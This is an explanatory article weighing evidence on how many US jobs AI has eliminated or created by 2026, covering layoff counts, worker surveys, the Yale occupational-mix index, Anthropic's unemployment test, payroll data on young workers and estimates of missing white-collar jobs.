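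Misreporting is a more serious problem, because a few wrong answers can greatly inflate the estimate for a rare event. Even if the true share were 0.13% and everyone in that group answered yes, mistaken yes answers from 2.9% of the other respondents would bring the survey's figure to 3%. Some people in online panels rush through questionnaires. Others may count losing a freelance client or a second job, or having their hours cut, as losing a job, which isn't exactly wrong but goes well beyond what Challenger and Goldman count. YouGov's respondents also chose to join its panel, so their experience of AI may differ from that of other workers.

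Survey respondents can also be sincerely wrong about why they lost their jobs. Dismissed workers rarely see the budget discussions behind the decision, so if the company announced that AI had made their team unnecessary, they will probably believe it. AI washing can therefore inflate the survey figures as well as the layoff tallies. A warning on social media could have the same effect by making AI the first explanation that comes to mind. Workers can also make the opposite mistake, for example when a firm tells an employee that sales are down and then buys software to do the job. Dixon acknowledges that workers find it hard to know whether AI is to blame. About as many respondents were unsure whether they had lost a job to AI as were sure that they had.

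The survey also left out people who were out of work, including anyone who had lost a job to AI and not found another. The 3% is therefore too low, but probably not by much. About 7 million Americans were unemployed that summer, and even if one in ten had lost a job to AI, that would add only 0.7 million to the 4.8 million.

The survey's figure of 4.8 million is possible. At 1.7 million layoffs and discharges a month, employers would have ended about 73 million jobs between January 2023 and July 2026, and AI would have to have caused about one in 15 of these. However, when Gallup asked laid-off workers for the main cause, only 1% named AI or automation, which would be about 730,000 of the 73 million jobs. This estimate is rough, because Gallup's question covers a different set of layoffs and asks only for the main cause. But it seems more believable than either 208,000 or 4.8 million, because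 Gallup started with people who had definitely been laid off, which leaves less room for careless answers.

Dixon's respondents reported more gains than losses. About 6% said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, such as labelling data for AI systems, and about 9% said they had won a promotion or other advancement because of it. The same kinds of error could inflate these figures, and a worker who is good with AI may credit it for a promotion that was due anyway. The sample also favours gains because it includes only people with jobs. It therefore includes people who found AI-related jobs and kept them, but leaves out those who lost jobs to AI and are still looking for work.

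## Total employment and unemployment since ChatGPT

Government surveys count who has a job without asking why anyone lost one, so they provide a check on what employers and workers say. If AI had already eliminated millions more jobs than it created, unemployment would probably be rising, or the mix of occupations would be changing unusually fast. Most studies that look for such an economy-wide effect have found none. But a loss as small as the 208,000 layoffs that companies have attributed to AI would not show up in the surveys.

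### The job market in November 2026

The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, with 6.9 million people out of work, according to J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026). Payrolls fell by 6,000, after an average gain of 67,000 a month over the previous year. Economists had expected 90,000 new jobs, and the Labor Department cut its earlier figures for September and October by 78,000 jobs, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

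The unemployment rate is low partly because fewer people are looking for work. Rainey reports that the labour force shrank by 1 million people over the year. If all of them had instead been looking for a job, the rate would have been about 4.6%. That is an upper limit, since some must have retired or left the country.

Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, whom Rainey quotes, called the report "awesomely strong" because employers can't add many jobs when most people who want one already have one. Pay is evidence against this explanation, because employers struggling to find staff would normally have to raise pay faster. Hourly wages rose by 3% over the year, while prices rose by 3.7%.

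AI is not an obvious cause of November's job losses. The largest loss Rainey lists was 31,000 jobs in leisure and hospitality, which employs many of the cooks and bartenders whose work had no observed exposure to AI. Even that loss may be statistical noise, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics described total payrolls as "essentially unchanged" and saw little or no change in any major industry, according to Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026).

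### How fast the mix of occupations is changing

The Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale University, has looked for signs that AI is moving people out of some occupations and into others. It published its first results on 1 October 2025, in a report by Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and colleagues, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025). The main tool is a dissimilarity index, which measures how far the mix of occupations has moved from a starting point:

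index = ½ × the sum, over all occupations, of |share of workers now − share of workers at the start|

Suppose an economy has three occupations. Clerks fall from 30% to 25% of workers, builders rise from 30% to 32% and nurses from 40% to 43%. The changes of 5, 2 and 3 points add up to 10, and the index is half of that, 5 points. This means that 5% of workers would have to switch occupation to restore the original mix. The formula halves the sum because each move appears in it twice, once in the occupation that shrank and once in the one that grew.

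The researchers calculated the index from the monthly household survey, starting in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. To compare the speed of change, they did the same for office computers, starting in 1984, and the internet, starting in 1996. *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, a Brookings article by members of the team, reports that the mix of occupations changed slightly faster in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release than in the earlier periods.

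According to a summary by the marketing firm Stan Ventures, the mix of occupations shifted by about 7 percentage points in the six years after 1996. The shift since ChatGPT's release was about one point larger than at the same stage of the internet period, a difference of roughly 1.7 million of the 166 million Americans in work. But the faster change had begun before ChatGPT appeared, so the researchers doubted that AI was the main cause.

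They also ran two tests using exposure scores. In the first, they sorted workers into occupations with high, medium and low exposure and found that the share in each group had barely changed. In the second, they looked at the previous jobs of unemployed people. If AI were displacing workers, a growing share of the unemployed should come from highly exposed occupations, but they found no such pattern.

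The index measures the amount of change but not its direction, so a boom in nursing can raise it as much as a collapse in clerical work. If every occupation lost a tenth of its jobs, the index would stay at zero. It would also miss a firm that stopped hiring junior programmers and hired senior ones instead. The team says the method might miss a small disruption but would certainly detect a very large one.

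Dave Friedman, who writes a newsletter on Substack, objects that AI has changed work in ways these tools can't detect. He has a point about the content of jobs, since the survey still counts a programmer who now spends the day checking AI's code as a programmer. The objection is weaker about job losses, because the survey counts a programmer who is out of work as unemployed, at least while they are looking for another job.

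The lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 reached much the same conclusion with another year of data. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* reports that the analysis found no connection between measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, and that shifts in occupations had not clearly followed AI's arrival. The first report had found that exposure scores were poorly related to actual use of Claude, so a test based on use addresses one possible criticism of that report.

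Recent changes in the mix of occupations also look ordinary over a longer period. According to the research review from Brookings, the mix changed faster between 2019 and 2024 than in several earlier decades, but more slowly than in the 1910s, 1940s and 1950s, when Americans were moving from farms to factories and then offices. The 2019–2024 period also includes the pandemic, which closed restaurants and increased warehouse employment for reasons unrelated to AI.

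### Unemployment among exposed workers

Anthropic tested directly whether unemployment had risen among the workers most likely to feel AI's effects. Its economists matched their observed exposure scores to people in the household survey, which records the last job of anyone who is unemployed. They then compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% whose jobs had no exposure, before and after ChatGPT's release:

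effect = (change in the exposed group's unemployment rate) − (change in the unexposed group's rate)

If the exposed group's rate rose from 2.5% to 3.2% and the other group's from 5.0% to 5.5%, the effect would be 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 percentage points. The subtraction is meant to remove anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general slowdown.

Unemployment rose slightly more in the exposed group, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The economists estimate that they could have detected a difference of about one percentage point. A white-collar recession on the scale of 2007–2009, when American unemployment doubled, would have raised the exposed group's rate from 3% to 6%, which they could easily have detected.

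The comparison group is a weak point of this test. In the pandemic, unemployment rose much more among workers with no exposure to AI, because they usually had to work in person, so the two groups do not respond equally to a shock. Data-centre construction may also lower unemployment among electricians, which would widen the gap with office workers even if no office worker has lost a job to AI. And if laid-off analysts spend less in cafés and the cafés then lay off waiters, unemployment rises in both groups and the gap between them understates the job losses.

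Other researchers have used the same household survey and reached different answers. Brookings describes a 2025 study by Eckhardt and Goldschlag in which unemployment rose less in the more exposed occupations on each of several exposure measures. By contrast, in a later analysis from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, Kaymak (2026) reports that since late 2022 unemployment has risen more in occupations whose tasks AI is better able to do, especially among young workers.

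Kaymak found that workers in these occupations were not losing their jobs any faster than before, but were taking longer to find new ones. A standard formula shows why that is enough to raise unemployment. If a share s of workers lose their jobs each month and a share f of the unemployed find one, the unemployment rate settles at

u = s / (s + f)

With s at 1% and f at 25%, the rate is 1 / 26, or 3.8%. If f falls to 20%, the rate rises to 1 / 21, or 4.8%, even though employers dismiss no more people than before.

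Kaymak's result and Anthropic's may be compatible, since Anthropic's estimate was also positive and its test could not have detected a rise of less than a point. Kaymak also published eight months later and measured exposure by what AI can do instead of what people use it for, and either difference could have affected the results. Longer job searches may also have causes other than AI. Many exposed occupations are office jobs in industries that hired too many people during the pandemic, and an unemployed software tester in such an industry would face a slow market with or without AI.

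Goldman Sachs has evidence that agrees with Kaymak's. Lichtenberg reports that parts of the economy with higher AI adoption have weaker payroll growth outside manufacturing and higher unemployment, and that the bank considers the relationship statistically significant. This seems to conflict with the Yale update, but Goldman compares industries while Yale's tests mainly follow occupations. An industry can shrink while people in its typical occupations find work elsewhere, as when a programmer moves from a software company to a hospital. Neither correlation shows how the industries that adopted AI would have fared without it.

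### Pay and hours in Denmark

Danish administrative records allow a more precise test because they include earnings and hours worked. According to a summary by the digital agency Digital Applied (2026), the economists Humlum and Vestergaard studied the adoption of AI tools in 2023 and 2024 among 25,000 employees at 7,000 firms and found no significant effect on wages or hours.

The Danish study avoids some of the problems with exposure scores because it looks at whether people took up AI tools. A worker who never uses AI doesn't count as affected, even if it could do their tasks. The study's finding on pay conflicts with the decline that Edlich and Slok reported for heavily exposed American occupations. They estimated a 24.3% decline in real wage growth for service workers, which is hard to believe as an effect of chatbots, so the Danish result seems more reliable.

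The Danish study ends in 2024, before AI agents could do long pieces of work on their own. Its data on employees' pay and hours can't show the people whom firms never hired.

### Jobs credited to AI

AI can also add jobs. The largest estimate is about one million, which The Economist published in September 2026 and Noah Smith quotes in his newsletter Noahpinion. It seems to combine about 320,000 jobs in five industries that build or equip data centres, from electrical contracting to equipment manufacturing, with about 730,000 professional jobs in the occupations closest to the AI boom, such as software development, engineering and data science.

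Both numbers count jobs "above trend", meaning jobs beyond what earlier or broader growth would have produced, so they depend on a growth rate that nobody observed. Suppose an industry had 3 million workers in 2023 and grew by 14% while comparable industries grew by 4%. The extra 10% comes to 300,000 jobs. If the industry would have grown by 7% anyway, perhaps because the government was also paying for new power lines, AI accounts for only 210,000.

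Using a similar method, Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment linked to data centres has risen by 319,000 since 2022 relative to the wider trend in construction. Lichtenberg notes that this figure is not a headcount and that the work ends when the buildings are finished. The estimate was 212,000 in June 2026 and grew by half in the next six months.

Goldman's total is nearly identical to The Economist's 320,000, but the match is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would provide, because both compare fast-growing industries with a trend and probably count many of the same electricians. Pay is better evidence that the boom is real. In the year to June, average hourly earnings rose by more than 13% in electrical-equipment manufacturing and nearly 8% among electrical contractors, compared with 3% for all workers in November.

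The 730,000 professional jobs are much less certain. Some of those engineers build AI systems, but others design bridges, and the calculation credits all of their above-trend growth to AI. It also counts only occupations that grew quickly. A fair balance would subtract the shortfall in clerical and support jobs, though that could also have causes other than AI. Goldman Sachs reports that technology's share of total employment has dropped below its long-term trend. That doesn't contradict The Economist, since many developers work in banks and shops, but it shows how much the result depends on which group a researcher picks.

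Smith cites a Census Bureau survey in which most firms said AI had not changed their total employment, and more of the rest reported an increase than a decrease. Among firms that use AI, 44% said it enhanced work an employee already did, 10% said it performed a task an employee used to do, and 11% said it introduced a task nobody had been doing. These figures count each firm equally, so a firm that hires one person counts as much as a firm that cuts 500. Smith also cites a 2026 study by Kharazian, Simon and Stevens in which companies that adopt more AI tend to hire more people, including beginners. But growing companies have more money for new software, so their growth may explain why they adopt more AI.

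Employment in AI-exposed occupations has grown more for men than for women, and the gap comes largely from workers without a bachelor's degree, according to Nicole Smith's Pew Research Center analysis, *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (2026). Women who do clerical work without a degree may therefore be losing ground even as total employment in these occupations rises.

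Fortune (2026) reports that Goldman's estimate of AI's net effect improved between spring and June, from a loss of 16,000 jobs a month to a loss of 11,000, almost entirely because of data-centre construction. This improvement may not last, because the net loss would grow again if construction slowed and nothing else changed.

### Call centres

Customer service is second only to computer programming in exposure to AI in Anthropic's data, and it is where a decline in employment is easiest to see. Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that call-centre employment worldwide had fallen 5.3% from its December 2023 peak, which followed more than a decade of growth. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

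Goldman's figures for North America look far worse, but they are relative to trend, not peak. According to Webull's *Goldman Sachs Sounds New AI Jobs Alarm*, call-centre employment is 39% below trend in the United States and 33% below trend in Canada. If an industry of 100,000 people had been growing by 5% a year and then stopped growing, after four years it would be 18% below its trend of about 122,000 without having shrunk.

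Call-centre employment in a rich country can also fall below trend because companies move the work abroad. When an American airline moves its phone line to Manila, call-centre employment falls in the United States but not worldwide. The Philippine industry association says its contact-centre and business-process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, The Straits Times reported in November 2026. Some of those workers do bookkeeping or medical coding, so the figure doesn't prove that the country's call centres grew.

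However, offshoring can't explain a fall in the worldwide total. AI is a plausible cause, along with websites and apps that let customers change a booking without talking to anyone. The two sets of figures fit a slow decline that starts in rich countries while some of their work still moves to the Philippines, which is cheaper. Workers in the Philippines may be affected later.

High exposure to AI does not always lead to fewer jobs. Smith points out that the number of human translators has held up, although translation is among the things language models do best.

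### How large a loss the surveys could miss

A monthly change in the household survey must reach about 600,000 to be statistically significant. Companies have attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI, which would fall short of that threshold even if they had all happened in one month. They have averaged about 5,000 a month, less than 1% of the threshold. If all 208,000 people were out of work at the same time, they would add 0.12 percentage points to the unemployment rate, which moved by nearly that much in November alone. They would move Yale's index by at most about 0.13 points.

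The 208,000 would be hard to detect in the survey. It covers about 60,000 of roughly 130 million American households, so each surveyed household represents about 2,200. The sample would include about 95 of the 208,000, with two or three added each month, and most would have found another job by the time an interviewer called.

Anthropic's test is more sensitive because it averages many months of data, and its detection limit is one percentage point. The most exposed quarter of the labour force is about 43 million people, so one point is about 430,000 unemployed people. If everyone displaced by AI came from this quarter and spent six months looking for work, the number unemployed because of AI at any time would be six times the number displaced each month.

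| Estimate of jobs lost to AI | Jobs a month | Unemployed at any time | Rise in the exposed quarter's unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs that employers attributed to AI | 5,000 | 30,000 | 0.07 points |
| Goldman's net estimate, June 2026 | 11,000 | 66,000 | 0.15 points |
| Based on Gallup's 1% of laid-off workers | 17,000 | 102,000 | 0.24 points |
| Smallest effect Anthropic could detect | 72,000 | 430,000 | 1.0 points |
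| Based on Dixon's survey of workers | 112,000 | 670,000 | 1.6 points |

The first three estimates are all far below what the test could detect, so its null result is consistent with each of them and with zero. It is evidence against the highest figure, the 4.8 million implied by Dixon's survey. The test could still have missed displacement on that scale if workers typically found a new job in less than about four months, or if many came from less exposed occupations or stopped looking for work.

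Choosing a comparison may cause larger errors than sampling does. The labour force shrank by 1 million in a year, nearly five times the 208,000, for a mixture of reasons. Even with a perfect count of American workers, researchers would still have to guess how many jobs there would have been without AI. They would also be measuring an early stage, since only 25% of US workplaces used AI in Goldman's latest tracker and the bank's economist Joseph Briggs expects wide adoption to take around ten years.

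## Slower hiring of young and white-collar workers

When ChatGPT came out, workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in ADP's payroll sample, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, so employers could hire far fewer of them without much changing total employment or the overall mix of occupations that the Yale team tracks. In August 2025 Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that employment in this age group was declining in the occupations most exposed to AI. Economists have since disagreed about how much of the decline AI caused.

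### Six facts from payroll records

Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations into five groups by their beta scores and followed employment by age in each group, at the same firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. Each group contains the same number of occupations, but the number of workers varies. In the lab's monthly update of the data, the most exposed group accounts for 38% of the jobs and the least exposed for 6%.

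In the August 2026 revision, the researchers set out six facts:

1. There is no sign of displacement across the economy. Employment in the whole sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.
2. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed ones. Experienced workers have no comparable gap.
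3. The gap has widened steadily, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.
4. It comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young workers, not from more of them leaving.
5. The declines occur where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Where they mostly use it as a helper, employment is flat or rising.
6. Employers have changed how many people they employ, but not base pay.

For the 19%, the two most exposed fifths count as exposed and the other three as less exposed. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the others. For every 100 jobs in November 2022, there were 89 in the first group and 110 in the second by June 2026:

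0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81

Employment in the exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the other occupations. The number of jobs in them fell by 11%, so it would be wrong to say that AI had eliminated 19% of these jobs.

The 19% may also count some people twice. A graduate who can't find a marketing job and becomes a home health aide lowers the exposed group's 89 and raises the other group's 110. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 1.9%. If such switching caused the whole gap, both groups would have ended at about 98 without it, and the exposed occupations would be 9% short instead of 19%.

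Nearly everyone aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 was between 18 and 22 when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the figures for the two months cover mostly different people. The fall means that the later group found fewer of these jobs than the earlier group had, which can happen without any dismissals. Young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and that likelihood fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure.

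A general hiring slowdown could produce some of the same pattern. About a quarter of workers aged 22 to 25 turn 26 each year, so employers have to keep hiring to hold the group's size steady. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more people enter them at 22 or later, when a slowdown would affect them. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar divergence in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds. They also cite a study of Californian unemployment claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed college-educated workers, so reduced hiring may not fully explain the pattern.

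The fifth fact is the most specific to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations on automating, complementary and total use of Claude at the same time. Where automating use was one standard deviation higher, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for 22- to 25-year-olds and 4 points lower for 26- to 30-year-olds, with little difference for older workers. Where complementary use was higher, employment grew slightly faster among workers in their forties. The usage figures come from one company's product, and that company's own model classified the conversations, but higher interest rates seem unlikely to explain this pattern by age and type of use.

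The declines are clearest in occupations such as software development and customer service, where employment fell among the youngest workers and grew among older ones. Among home health aides, whose work is little exposed to AI, employment grew most for the youngest workers. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, employment has shrunk by 4.5% a year for young women and 2.5% a year for young men.

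The sixth fact covers only base pay, which excludes bonuses, shares and commissions. These are largest in well-paid jobs exposed to AI, so employers may have cut pay in ways the records don't show.

### Why the headline number changed

Earlier versions of the study reported a different measure, from a regression that compares workers within the same firm in the same month to remove firm-level shocks. If a software company cuts all its staff by a tenth because it lost a big customer, the cut doesn't affect the estimate. The regression shows a decline only if the company's young workers in exposed jobs did worse than its other young workers. This relative decline was 13% in data up to July 2025, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues raised the estimate to 16% in the November 2025 version.

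In August 2026 they switched to comparing 89 with 110 directly, which needs no statistical model. On that measure the gap grew by four percentage points in eleven months, from 15% in July 2025 to 19%. Subtracting 13 from 19 would give six points, but the 13% figure came from the earlier method.

The researchers improved how they match job titles to occupations and filled in missing titles from workers' own records. When they applied the August 2025 rules to the new data, the estimate for the most exposed fifth shrank from 11.7 to 5.3 log points (at this size, a log point is close to 1%). An estimate of 5.3 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). The estimate for the second most exposed fifth held up, at 12.8 log points compared with 10.5 before. Both estimates are statistically significant under looser rules about which firms to include.

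In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge that this sensitivity raises fair questions about how much of the pattern AI caused. The simple comparison is easier to understand and check, but it includes the effects of everything else that happened to these occupations after 2022.

### Vacancies that fell before ChatGPT

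One of the main objections to blaming AI is that hiring in exposed occupations had weakened before ChatGPT existed. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, in *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), found that job postings fell more in AI-exposed occupations, but that the fall began earlier in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. According to Brookings, they think the timing fits rising interest rates better than the launch of language models. Morgan Frank and colleagues found similar results. In Oregon Public Broadcasting's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming dates the decline in junior hiring to about six months before ChatGPT.

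The payroll records also show trends that predate ChatGPT. During the pandemic, young workers' employment held up much better in exposed occupations, where many people could work from home. By mid-2020 the most exposed fifth had gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed, compared with 2018–2019. It has since lost about 30, which leaves it about 17 points lower relative to the least exposed than in 2018–2019.

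Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the pandemic gain had disappeared by November 2022. If the decline had only been a correction, it should have stopped there, but it continued for more than three years, which is good evidence that it was more than a return to normal. The continued decline doesn't show that AI became the cause in November 2022, because the decline was already under way and could have continued for the same reasons as before.

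Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept part of the objection. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, they report that with firm-level controls the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and that other factors probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. The later date fits an AI explanation better. Few employers could have reorganised their work around a chatbot in the first weeks after its release, though some may have cut hiring because they expected AI to do the work later.

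### Interest rates, education and remote work

Exposed occupations differ from others in more than their use of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested three of these differences by comparing occupations that were similar in each respect. The table gives the gap in employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, from November 2022 to June 2026.

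| Difference between occupations taken into account | Firms followed since 2018 (percentage points) | Firms followed since 2021 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

None of the four estimates in the last two rows is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

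Accounting for interest rates makes almost no difference to the gap. The jobs most sensitive to rates, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. But the measure of sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss the harm that higher rates did in 2022 to software companies that relied on cheap funding. The better argument against interest rates as the cause is that the gap kept widening long after they peaked.

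Adjusting for education roughly halves the gap in one sample and cuts it by more than two thirds in the other. If young people with degrees have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI, the smaller estimates are nearer the truth. One possible reason is the pandemic, which closed schools and colleges in mid-2020, when people aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 were 16 to 19. But if AI is replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, education is part of how AI affects employment, and adjusting for it removes some of the effect the researchers want to measure.

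The researchers also compared occupations by their share of graduates. Where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, employment grew in the occupations least exposed to AI and shrank in the most exposed, and this split extended to workers as old as 30. A shortage of jobs for graduates can't easily explain that. Where more than 70% have a degree, young workers' employment fell overall, with little difference between the more and less exposed occupations.

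Deming's preferred explanation is remote work. Managers may find it harder to train beginners they never meet in person, so they may prefer people who already know the job. According to OPB, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that companies were less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that can be done remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment.

Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring largely disappears once they account for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same equation on payroll data, the link with AI grew stronger and remote work no longer predicted less junior hiring. The difference must come from the data. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings and defined junior by role, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records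 and defined it by age. Neither source covers the whole labour market, so the dispute remains open. Young workers also lost ground in exposed jobs that people normally do on site, such as bank teller and receptionist, which is evidence against a pure remote-work explanation.

The two causes may also be connected. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that firms that adopted remote work were more likely to adopt generative AI later. A company that already works through documents and video calls has less to change before software can do some of its work.

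### A smaller gap in national surveys

The gap is much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 2.2 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth. The margin of error runs from 5.5 points behind to 1.1 points ahead. Over the same period the gap in the ADP sample was 13.2 points.

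In office industries (professional services, information and finance), the two sources show similar gaps, 21.3 points in the Census survey and 23.1 in ADP's records. Most of the disagreement comes from education, health and public administration, where the most exposed occupations did 24.5 points better than the least exposed in the Census survey but 7.4 points worse at ADP's clients.

A change in the Census Bureau's method explains some of the difference between its survey and ADP's records. The bureau revised its immigration estimates, which changed how much weight each respondent carries. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues weighted all respondents equally, the gap in the whole survey rose from 2.2 to 4.7 points, still about a third of the gap in ADP's records. ADP's clients are also larger than typical firms. If young people who would once have joined a big company now work for a small one,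 ADP's records show a loss even though national employment has not fallen.

The 19% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to all young Americans. The evidence is stronger for young office workers, for whom a survey and independently collected payroll records give almost the same figure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that government employment records analysed in a Census Bureau working paper show a consistent pattern by age and industry.

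### Recent graduates in the summer of 2026

If employers are hiring fewer beginners, unemployment among new graduates might be expected to rise. Zahn (2026), in *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?*, reports a 5.6% unemployment rate for recent graduates in May 2026, well above the rate for all workers. This alone doesn't show that AI raised graduate unemployment.

Fairlie and Wu used the monthly household survey to look for a rise in unemployment in June, July and August 2026 among people aged 22 to 25 who were no longer studying and whose highest degree was a bachelor's. Most new graduates start looking for work in summer, and their unemployment rate is then nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year, so a fair test has to compare one summer with another. Fairlie and Wu chose 2026 because it may be the first year in which enough employers used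 AI to affect a graduating class.

Recent graduates' unemployment was not significantly higher in the summer of 2026 than in the previous four summers. Nor had it risen significantly faster than unemployment among older graduates or young workers without a degree. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking did not change these results. There was some evidence that unemployment was linked to whether an occupation allows remote work.

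Fairlie and Wu's study is the most direct evidence against a sudden crisis for new graduates. It is weaker evidence against a gradual decline, because the summers of 2023 to 2025 would already include part of it. Young workers without a degree are also an imperfect comparison group if AI affects them too, as the payroll records for customer service suggest. The household survey reaches few recent graduates, so the study could have missed a modest rise.

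The same problem affects the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*. Unemployment rose over three years among young people both with and without degrees, which the institute's researchers take as a sign that AI is unlikely to be the cause. The argument works if AI threatens only graduate jobs. More reassuringly, they also found that 85% of young graduates work in occupations where employment has grown strongly in recent years.

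Employ America, a research and advocacy group, argues from timing that the decline in recent graduates' employment advantage began without AI. Recent graduates are more likely to have a job than workers in general, but this advantage peaked at 12.1 percentage points in the summer of 2021 and had already shrunk by 0.6 points when ChatGPT came out. It shrank by another full point in the following year, about twice as fast. AI was not necessarily the cause, since 2023 was also a year of high interest rates and layoffs at technology companies.

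### How exposed jobs can shrink while unemployment holds steady

Unemployment depends on whether people have any job, while the payroll study tracks employment in particular kinds of job. If 1,000 employed people aged 22 to 25 had been spread across occupations like the ADP sample in November 2022, 570 would have worked in exposed occupations and 430 in less exposed ones. By June 2026, the exposed group would have fallen by 11% to 507 and the less exposed group would have risen by 10% to 473, for a total of 980. Exposed occupations would have 63 fewer young workers, but the whole age group would have only 20 fewer.

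If the number of young people stayed the same and all 20 were looking for work, the group's unemployment rate would rise by about two percentage points over three and a half years. If half of them went to graduate school or stopped looking, it would rise by about one point. Fairlie and Wu leave out students, and their comparison with earlier summers would pick up only part of the rise. The national rise would probably be smaller still, because the ADP sample has a larger share of exposed jobs than the economy does.

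The 43 extra young people in less exposed jobs count as employed whether or not they wanted those jobs. A steady unemployment rate therefore doesn't show that graduates are getting the work they trained for. It is also weak evidence about pay, or about where they will be in ten years without the experience of a first office job.

The decline hardly affects total employment. If young workers' jobs in exposed occupations had grown as fast as the others, employment in the whole ADP sample would be less than 1% higher.

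### The missing white-collar jobs

White-collar employment as a whole is also lower than expected, though the size of the shortfall depends heavily on the comparison. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The researchers estimated that if white-collar employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019, the United States would have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs. It has about 31.9 million, which is 1.5 million (4.5%) fewer.

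White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the shortfall of 1.5 million workers to slower hiring, not layoffs. That agrees with the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, although they found a gap only among young workers, while the 1.5 million includes workers of every age.

Like the counts of jobs credited to AI, the shortfall depends on the growth rate that researchers assume. If there were 30 million white-collar jobs in 2019, seven years of 1.5% annual growth would bring the total to 33.3 million, and 1.9% growth would bring it to 34.2 million. That difference of less than half a percentage point a year changes the shortfall by 900,000 jobs. With growth of 0.9% a year, the total would be 31.9 million and there would be no shortfall.

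Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, had earlier estimated a shortfall twice as large, about 3 million jobs, or 8%. His *Three Million Missing Jobs* extended the 1.9% annual growth of 2015 to 2019, a period without a recession. The lower estimate's path starts in 2005, so it includes the financial crisis and its aftermath, which would lower the average growth rate. A shortfall of 3 million that equals 8% implies about 37 million expected jobs, not 33.4 million, so the two estimates also seem to cover different sets of jobs. Levanon calls his figure an approximation and thinks that even a cautious version would leave 2 million jobs missing.

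Both estimates subtract actual jobs from a trend, so they measure the combined effect of everything that changed after 2019 and can't identify the cause. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the reversal of heavy hiring during the pandemic as possible causes. Remote work may also have made it easier to send office jobs abroad, and companies may have needed fewer office workers after decades of expansion. But the 4.4 million jobs added elsewhere make a general slump an unlikely explanation.

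The timing also casts doubt on AI as the cause, because the fall began in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, when few employers had put it to serious use. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services had together cut jobs over the previous three years, and that the cuts started long before advances in AI threatened wider losses. AI could still have prolonged the decline after something else started it.

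The Burning Glass Institute lists the November report as *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. Its subtitle, about how AI is "narrowing the first rung of office careers", makes a stronger claim than its researchers do. The evidence for this narrowing comes from job postings. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average for 2021 to 2026, while across the broader economy it hardly changed.

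The postings are better evidence about AI than the 1.5 million figure because they allow a comparison between industries that use AI widely and the rest of the economy. But the effect is small. If 20% of an industry's postings were normally for beginners, a drop of 3% to 8% would lower that share to between 18.4% and 19.4%. The average also includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, when employers short of staff may have been more willing to hire beginners.

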